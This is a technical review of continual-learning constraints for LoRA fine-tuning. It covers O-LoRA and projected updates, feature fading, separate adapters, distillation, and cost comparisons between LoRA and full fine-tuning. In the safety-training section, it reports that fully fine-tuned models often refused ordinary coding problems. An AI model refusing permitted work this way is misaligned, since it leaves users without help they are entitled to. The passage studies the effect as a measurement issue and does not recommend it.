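O-LoRA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, trains a new LoRA adapter for each task while the earlier adapters stay frozen and switched on. In the official code, a penalty pushes every row of the new matrix A to be perpendicular to every row of the earlier ones:

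AᵢAₜᵀ = 0 for every earlier task i

(The paper's formulas apply this condition to the output matrix instead.) The method uses the earlier adapters' directions in place of the gradients from earlier tasks, so the developer doesn't have to store those gradients.

Two later studies, *Bilinear Optimization Divergence* (Wang, Su and Ma, 2026) and *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), also compared O-LoRA with adding adapters without the penalty. The table gives accuracy at the end of each sequence.

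| Study | Model and sequence | No penalty | O-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | T5-large, 4 text-classification tasks | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | T5-large, 15 tasks | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Wang, Su and Ma | Qwen3-8B, 4 text-classification tasks | 80.2% | 80.3% |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 20 invented facts | 44.4% | 46.7% |

The large benefit in the original experiments nearly disappears in the newer models. On the 15-task sequences, Wang, Chen and colleagues also used different penalty weights for different tasks, from 0.02 to 5, which is hard to do without knowing the tasks in advance. Separate models for the 15 tasks averaged 78.1%.

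The effect may be small partly because the adapters are already almost perpendicular. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, the penalty cut the average overlap between adapters' input directions from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560, and two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a space that size would overlap by about 16/2560, or 0.006. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* likewise found no significant benefit on a sequence of image tasks, where the angle between tasks was about 60° with or without the penalty.

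The training examples mattered much more. When O'Neill and colleagues taught every fact by repeating one sentence in two formats, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts after twenty updates. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. In a follow-up test, how well the model retained a fact depended on how they taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught that fact.

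### Protecting old inputs instead of old adapters

Perpendicular adapters can still act on the same inputs. Suppose one adapter reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the next reads the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). On the input (2, 1) from the masking example, their scores are 2 and 1, so the new adapter changes the output for an old input. It would leave that output unchanged only if it read a direction perpendicular to the input itself, such as (1, −2).

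Wang, Su and Ma add this stricter condition to O-LoRA. They collect activations from earlier tasks and store the leading directions in a matrix V. Before training a new adapter, they remove those directions from A, which doesn't change the model's output because B starts at zero. After every optimizer step, they remove the same directions from the update to A. This keeps AV = 0, so BAV = 0 for any B.

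In a two-task test on Qwen3-8B, the size of the update's effect along V was 7.72% of the size of the whole update for ordinary O-LoRA and 0.002% for the strict version. Over four tasks, the strict version reduced forgetting from 2.20 points to 0.43 and raised final accuracy from 80.3% to 81.3%.

A developer who keeps retraining a single adapter needs a further restriction. Even if A starts at A₀ and its changes avoid V, a change ΔB in the other matrix still produces ΔB A₀V. Freezing B after the first task and projecting A's steps together cut the ratio from 19.12% to 0.005%, while either measure alone left it above 15%.

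An experiment in *KeepLoRA* (2026) also supports protecting activations. Keeping updates perpendicular to both the main directions of the pretrained weights and the dominant directions of earlier activations raised accuracy at the end of a task sequence by 10.7 points. Keeping them perpendicular to the weight directions alone raised it by only 1.1 points.

This form of orthogonality is the most promising for interpretability. If V contained every activation that a set of old texts produces at every adapted matrix, no layer's output on those texts would change, and the old SAE would return the same codes. In practice, V holds only the leading directions from a sample, so the outputs still change somewhat. Wang, Su and Ma measured accuracy and the ratio above. Running the anchor's SAE on the final model would show how much the remaining change affects the features.

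### Related tasks and a shrinking space

Separating tasks also stops them from building on one another. In *CoDe-LoRA*, Liu, Fang and He (2026) measure how much of an update lies along earlier adapters' input directions:

ρ = ‖ΔW P‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where P projects onto those directions. With O-LoRA's penalty, ρ was about 0.5%. Without it, ρ was 5% to 6%, and the average score on the next task before any training on it rose from 43.7 to 49.5. Liu, Fang and He attribute the gain to knowledge that related tasks share, but the comparison used one random seed. If two tasks both need "Arabic text", an adapter that has to avoid the earlier one's directions might learn a near-duplicate of the feature elsewhere, where the old dictionary wouldn't recognise it. According to the survey *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), several newer methods relax their projections to make learning easier.

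A matrix with 2,304 input directions has room for only 144 mutually perpendicular rank-16 adapters, so a long enough series of fine-tunes will run out of unused directions. Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) reached the limit sooner in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* because they adapted one small layer with 64 inputs. They trained 30 rank-4 adapters in turn, each to make an image classifier forget one class, and confined each adapter to directions that the earlier ones had not used.

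Sixteen rank-4 adapters should fill 64 dimensions. The free space shrank steadily for about 15 tasks, then levelled off near 23 dimensions instead of reaching zero. Accuracy on the classes to keep stayed near 58%, close to the original 60%, but accuracy on the classes meant to be forgotten rose from 34% after five tasks to 54% after 30. The constraint was still protecting the old structure, partly because new updates had less and less effect. Forgetting had already weakened by the tenth task, before the free space levelled off.

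### Features that rotate, fade or go unread

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting through changes to feature vectors, whose length gives the strength with which a layer represents the feature. A vector can rotate towards other features, which makes it harder to distinguish, or fade by becoming shorter. Either change can also cause later layers to misread the feature if they don't adjust. To measure how distinguishable feature i is, they use its capacity:

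Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the Arabic footnote example, with only the citation direction (1, 0) and the Arabic direction (0.6, 0.8), the Arabic feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 0.36), or 0.74. Turning the Arabic direction to (0.8, 0.6) lowers this to 0.61, while halving the original vector's length lowers it to 0.41. Later layers can correct a misreading by adjusting to the new vector, but they can't restore lost capacity.

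Masip and colleagues analysed a toy model that combines features linearly to predict an answer. Training on a new task doesn't change features that never occur in the new data, unless weight decay shrinks them. With an adapter on frozen weights, weight decay shrinks only the adapter. Features that occur in the new data but don't help with the new task are at greater risk. Over five tasks in a row, they overlapped more and faded. Adding more outputs or layers made the damage worse, and in deeper models even tasks with entirely separate features caused some forgetting.

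To study a real network, Masip and colleagues trained an image transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn. They then fitted a crosscoder to all five versions of the model, which gave each feature five vectors to compare, one for each version. For each task, they followed the five features that best predicted the answer and that the classifier relied on most.

Accuracy on old tasks fell, and the vectors for these features mostly became shorter, with little increase in overlap. To test whether the classifiers no longer matched the features' vectors, the researchers built new classifiers from the current vectors, weighted by the features' original importance. Accuracy recovered on the first task but only marginally on the others, so the shortening of the vectors seemed to be the main cause of the loss. In two earlier layers, features gained capacity.

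The paper calls these results preliminary. Some of the apparent fading could come from the crosscoder's sparsity penalty. Each task also had its own classifier in the main experiment, and features overlapped more in a variant with one classifier for all classes.

A result from O'Neill and colleagues looks more like a failure to retrieve stored information. In 54 cases, the model got every question about a fact wrong after the final update. But in half of those cases, a sentence stating the fact kept at least 69% of the log-probability it had gained from training. Log-probability can't show whether any feature survived.

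### What studies of several fine-tunes measured

At least 14 constraint studies have tested several updates in a row. Nine use orthogonal or projected updates: O-LoRA, CoDe-LoRA, *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, *KeepLoRA*, *SafeAnchor*, *Sculpting Subspaces*, *Subspace Geometry*, and the experiments on invented facts and on unlearning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA on six tasks in a row, and intruder dimensions built up. Lin and colleagues tested sparse memory on a stream of facts. The other three studies use feature penalties: SAE-FD, Ning and colleagues' feature budgets, and Faber and colleagues' SAE directions. The main experiments with SAILS and SAE-FT used one fine-tune at a time.

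These studies mostly measured accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that O-LoRA's penalty reduced changes in activations, but the total change doesn't show which features moved. The SAE-FD study went further and checked an SAE's reconstruction throughout the sequence of fine-tunes, but it used the same SAE as the penalty.

### Storing updates separately

A developer can keep drift from accumulating by training every adapter from the original model and using one at a time. Each adapted model is then only one fine-tune away from the original and needs its own drift check. In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, separate adapters forgot nothing on ten image tasks and scored 98.4%, while one shared adapter of the same rank scored 86.0%.

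To choose an adapter for each input, CoDe-LoRA stores the average representation of ten training examples from each task. It computes these averages with the frozen original model so that later training can't change them. It then uses the adapter for the task whose average is closest to the input. If none is close enough, it uses a shared adapter that combines knowledge from all the tasks. Over 15 tasks with T5-large, the task-specific adapters alone scored 76.5%, the shared adapter alone scored 65.0%, and the full system scored 79.1%.

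Oddly, the full system did better than always choosing the correct separate adapter, which gave only 77.5%. Liu, Fang and He also calibrate the scores of possible answers, which may explain some of the difference.

The shared adapter's formula keeps the adapter from growing without limit but weakens what it has learned from every task. After task t, the formula multiplies the old weights by √((t − 1)/t) and the new part by 1/√t. Each task's contribution after T tasks therefore has a factor of 1/√T, or 0.26 after 15 tasks.

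Using separate adapters or steering vectors together reintroduces interference. Suppose a latent switches on when its score exceeds 1, and two steering vectors each raise the score from 0 by 0.6. The latent switches on only when both vectors are applied. Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't prevent this, since both can have positive dot products with the same encoder row. An adapter in a later layer also receives activations that an earlier adapter has altered. Five adapters allow 26 combinations of two or more, so checking each adapter alone leaves most possible models untested.

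Merging adapters into the weights gives the same outputs as running them all at once, apart from rounding. In the unlearning experiment, merging 30 unconstrained adapters cut accuracy on the classes to keep from 60% to 13%. Merging the perpendicular adapters left it at 58%. A router that chose among adapters kept it at 59%, but accuracy on the classes to forget was also still 59%, so the router preserved accuracy largely because it did not apply the deletions.

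### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. A common loss compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token:

L = Σ p_teacher log(p_teacher / p_student)

The distillation formula contains no weights or activations. If the student is a new model, distillation can lose every weight constraint that kept the teacher readable, because masks, frozen matrices and perpendicular adapters all describe changes to weights that the student never had. If the student also has a different width, the old SAE can't take its activations as input. Even at equal width, the old SAE may not work, because models with identical outputs can represent features along different directions. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which two weight changes cancel out.

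O'Neill and colleagues use distillation to update an existing model rather than create a new one. The teacher is a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt. The student starts from the existing weights, so constraints and drift checks apply as in other fine-tunes. After twenty facts, the student correctly answered 13% of questions about earlier facts when it was trained on answers the teacher had written, and 27% to 31% when it wrote answers itself and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities for them. Ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples reached 46%.

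A developer could carry features into a new student by training a map A from the student's activations to the teacher's and adding ‖A h_student − h_teacher‖² to the loss. Gao and colleagues trained similar bridges between a dense model and a sparse one, whereas Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted their linear maps only after training. Neither experiment tested distillation after a series of constrained fine-tunes. A developer who tried this would need to check whether the old labels still fit the student's mapped activations, and then steer the student along the mapped directions to see whether it still uses the features.

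## Comparing what the constraints cost in performance

A constraint is useful only if the developer can accept its drawbacks. It can lower accuracy on the new task, damage the model's other abilities, add training compute, slow down the finished model, or require somebody to build and label a dictionary of features. A method that does well in one of these respects can do badly in another.

### Five costs

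Accuracy on the new task and damage to other abilities need separate tests because a model can do well on one and very badly on the other. The steering adapter FSRL reached a low preference loss on a 9B model, but the model's score in school mathematics fell to zero.

Training compute is easier to calculate. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² each for the forward pass, carrying the gradient back to earlier layers, and computing the gradient of the weights. Thinking Machines point out that LoRA skips the last step and adds only 6Nr for its two thin matrices of rank r. At N = 2,304 and rank 16, LoRA needs 68% of the compute of full fine-tuning per pass. A penalty that compares the model with a frozen copy adds N² for the copy's forward pass, which increases the compute of full fine-tuning by a third unless the developer has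 stored the copy's activations in advance.

Masks, penalties and merged LoRA adapters change only the values of existing weights, so the finished model runs at its original speed. An unmerged rank-16 adapter on the same matrix adds 2Nr multiplications to the original N², an increase of 1.4%. FSRL is slower because, for every token, it computes 65,536 scores in the SAE's encoder and another 65,536 in the adapter. This takes about 302 million multiplications, roughly a tenth of what the 2B model needs for everything else.

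Building a dictionary takes a lot of work, but several fine-tunes can share it. Wang, Ma and colleagues call the need for a pretrained SAE the main practical limitation of SAILS, their method for initializing an adapter from feature directions. They also warn that automatically written labels are often imprecise, so somebody has to check them. If checking takes 100 hours and a constraint spares the developer from repeating it after each of five fine-tunes, the constraint saves 500 hours. That might justify losing a point or two of accuracy, but only if the labels stay valid.

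### How to compare two methods fairly

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that LoRA's was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Multiplying the full fine-tuning rate by ten isn't a safe rule, though, since *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a median ratio of about 33. The loss changes little near the best rate, so the exact ratio is hard to estimate.

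*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the choice of learning rate can affect a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning. It tests both methods on recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 runs of each at learning rates fixed in advance. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. LoRA's rate was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, but both turned out to be four times too high. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so it would exaggerate the gap by about 3 points. More runs at the same rates would have made the exaggerated gap look more certain.

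The same problem affects comparisons among LoRA variants. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), the variants all reached about the same peak score once the learning rate was tuned for each. Those that start from chosen directions tended to need lower rates than ordinary LoRA. SAILS also starts from chosen directions, but Wang, Ma and colleagues trained it and LoRA at the same rate, so some of SAILS's lead may come from that rate suiting it better.

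Researchers should also compare forgetting at equal accuracy on the new task, because a model that has learned less will usually have forgotten less. Suppose they test an unconstrained and a constrained method several times during training and get these made-up results:

| Accuracy on the new task | Points lost on old tasks, unconstrained | Points lost on old tasks, constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 2 |
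| 65% | 2 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 6 |
| 74% | 9 | never reaches 74% |

Stopping unconstrained training early works better than the constraint, which loses more on old tasks at every new-task accuracy that both methods reach. An unconstrained run stopped at 70% on the new task would have lost only 4 points on old tasks, compared with 6 for the constrained run. Reporting only the final models would hide this, because the constraint then seems to offer a fair trade, giving up 4 points on the new task to lose 6 points on old tasks instead of 9.

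Researchers can draw such curves by saving the model at intervals or varying the strength of the constraint. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) varies the strength of a penalty on changes to LoRA's weights that matter for old data. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting but also made the model learn less, or more slowly. With a simple version of the penalty, the model kept about 4 points more of its old ability than with plain LoRA.

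That paper also tests a plain L2 penalty, which treats all changes to the adapter alike. Any method built on features should be compared with both this penalty and a random subspace of the same size, each tuned as carefully as the method. To assess interpretability, one axis of the plot should show feature overlap or the accuracy of old probes.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Researchers have compared these two methods more thoroughly than any others. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on code and mathematics. They used either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or 73 million to 103 million tokens of instruction data, and tuned the learning rate for each method. The table gives the best scores on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

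| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Code, instructions | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Even at this high rank, LoRA left a clear gap when trained on raw text. It nearly closed the gap when trained on instructions, but lower ranks didn't always. After four passes through the coding instructions, LoRA scored 41.7% at rank 64 and 35.8% at rank 16.

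Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting as the average score on three tests of common sense and science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 54.5% and the rank-256 LoRA model 61.7%. After training on mathematics instructions, the scores were nearly the same, at 55.9% and 56.7%. They also plotted the trade-off between learning and forgetting. On coding instructions, rank-256 LoRA forgot less at the same coding score, but on mathematics instructions full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off. "Learns less and forgets less" therefore describes many of these runs fairly well, but it doesn't always hold.

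A year later, Thinking Machines ran similar comparisons on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning under certain conditions, one of which is that the adapter is large enough for the data. Earlier work suggests that a model can store about 2 bits per parameter, and that text typically contains at most about 1 bit per token for the model to memorise. Rank-256 adapters on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B have 0.70 billion parameters, enough for about 1.4 billion bits. That is far too little for 20 billion tokens of raw text but ample for 103 million tokens of instructions. This matches Biderman and colleagues' experiments, where the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning closed on the instructions but not on the raw text.

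The calculation is only a rough guide. At rank 16, adapters on a model of that size could hold about 88 million bits, slightly more than they should need to learn the 73 million tokens of coding instructions. Yet rank 16 scored 14 points below full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it can't yet predict accurately when adapters will match full fine-tuning.

Performance also depends on where the developer puts the adapters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone, even with about the same number of parameters (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones didn't improve performance further. In some settings, LoRA also lost more performance than full fine-tuning with large batches, and a higher rank didn't help.

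Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. In the kind Thinking Machines tested, the model gets one reward per answer, which conveys about 1 bit of information. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. As expected from this comparison, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

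Newer tests mostly support this picture. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen and Llama models. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, which suggests that a small gap is real, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The adapters were large, with 3.1% to 12.6% as many parameters as the model, so the 98% figure may not hold at rank 8 or 16.

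LoRA does not always forget less than full fine-tuning, so developers who care about forgetting have to measure it on their own task. In *Least but not Last* (2026), the two methods reached almost the same accuracy on one dataset (92.95% for LoRA and 92.93% for full fine-tuning), but LoRA forgot slightly more (6.62 against 5.30). On another dataset, LoRA was more accurate (90.08% against 87.58%) and forgot less (0.43 against 2.69).

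### The dispute over safety training

Two papers from 2025, whose experiments differ in nearly every respect, seem to disagree about whether LoRA is good enough for teaching a model to refuse harmful requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, report that LoRA makes models about as safe as full fine-tuning does and preserves far more of their reasoning ability. Wang, Ma and colleagues write that LoRA consistently falls short of full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so they developed SAILS.

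| | Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Wang, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Reasoning models, 7B to 14B | Base models, 2B to 9B |
| Safety data | Harmful requests with brief refusals | Conversations in which the assistant stayed safe |
| LoRA | Rank 1, feed-forward matrices | Rank 16, one attention matrix in four or five layers |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
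| Learning rate, LoRA | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| Safety measure | Responses judged safe or unsafe | Responses rated from 1 to 5, plus a jailbreak attack |
| Other abilities tested | Competition mathematics, science, coding | Common sense, school science, reading |

Wang, Ma and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim. LoRA's safety rate was within 2 points of full fine-tuning's on all three models, and slightly higher on one. LoRA did slightly worse on all three models on a separate set of harmful instructions, and again under the jailbreak attack. But they put the adapters only on attention matrices, where Thinking Machines found that LoRA works worst. LoRA fell further short of the developers' instruction-tuned models, which had much more training of other kinds.

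Their preprint also cites two papers as evidence that LoRA underperforms. The main finding of the first, by Xue and Mirzasoleiman, is the opposite, and the second is about full fine-tuning damaging reasoning.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's comparison also has a weakness, because they used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for LoRA and full fine-tuning. If LoRA's best rate is ten or more times higher than full fine-tuning's, 0.00005 was probably too high for full fine-tuning, too low for LoRA, or both. They plotted the whole trade-off by testing every model after each pass through the data, but too high a rate could damage reasoning unnecessarily within the first pass, before the first test. Repeating the full fine-tuning at 0.000005 and testing it more often would show how much of LoRA's advantage remains.

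Excessive caution may also explain some of the apparent damage to reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary coding problems. They suspect that an earlier group reported high accuracy because its test began each answer for the model, which effectively forced it to write code. A model that can still write code under those conditions hasn't lost the skill, but its refusals still leave users without an answer.

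Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of when LoRA should work, based on a linear model in which the old and new tasks use perpendicular input directions. Once the rank is high enough for the new task, the loss on the old task is at most about

C × Δ / d

C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, Δ is the number of ranks beyond what the new task needs, and d measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. If the new task is refusing, which needs one rank, and the developer uses four, Δ is 3. For a complex old skill with d = 100, the loss on that skill is then at most 3% of C. For a simple one with d = 3, the bound is C, which guarantees nothing.

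They treat reasoning as a skill with a large d and instruction following as one with a small d. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse, LoRA no longer gave a good tradeoff between safety and instruction following, as the theory predicts. But this model was also much smaller than the reasoning models and from a different generation, so the type of skill may not be the reason.

Both papers' results can hold for the models they tested. LoRA on the feed-forward matrices is a sensible first choice for a reasoning model that has to keep its reasoning ability. Nobody has yet compared LoRA in its best configuration with SAILS on a base model that has to withstand attacks. Neither team reports whether the original model's features survived, although Wang, Ma and colleagues already had the SAEs to check.

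### Costs and gains by type of constraint

The table gives one result for each type of constraint. "Not measured" means the study didn't compare how features, circuits or modules changed during fine-tuning with how they changed under a suitable control.

| Constraint | Headline cost | Gain in preserved structure | Model size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapter (LoRA) | 3.9 points lower on coding than full fine-tuning | Not measured | 7B | Biderman and colleagues |
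| Few weights (sparse memory) | 2.9 points lower on medical questions than full fine-tuning | Not measured | 0.5B | Gupta and colleagues |
| Adapter from feature directions (SAILS with its subspace loss) | 1.6 points lower safety rate than without that loss | Not measured | 2B | Wang, Ma and colleagues |
| Feature penalty (SAE-FT) | About 70 minutes to build the SAE | Feature overlap 0.11 higher than with plain L2 | ViT-B/16, an image model | Morelli and colleagues |
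| Learned steering (FSRL) | 75.7 points lower on school mathematics than the original model | Not measured | 9B | Ferrao and colleagues |
| Sparse wiring (weight-sparse transformers) | At least 100 times the compute of a similar dense model | Not measured | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Gao and colleagues |
| Perpendicular adapters (strict O-LoRA) | None found; accuracy 1.0 point higher than with ordinary O-LoRA | Not measured | 8B | Wang, Su and Ma |

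We can't rank the constraints from these rows because the tasks and baselines differ. For instance, the 75.7-point loss came from one trained adapter and is weak evidence of how much performance fixed steering vectors lose.

To rank the constraints, researchers would have to apply them to the same model and task. Gemma-2-2B would be a practical choice because Google has already published SAEs for it. Testing six methods, each with five learning rates and three random seeds, would take 90 training runs, plus more to vary the strength of each constraint. The researchers could then plot feature overlap against accuracy on the new task and compare how much overlap each method preserves at the same accuracy.
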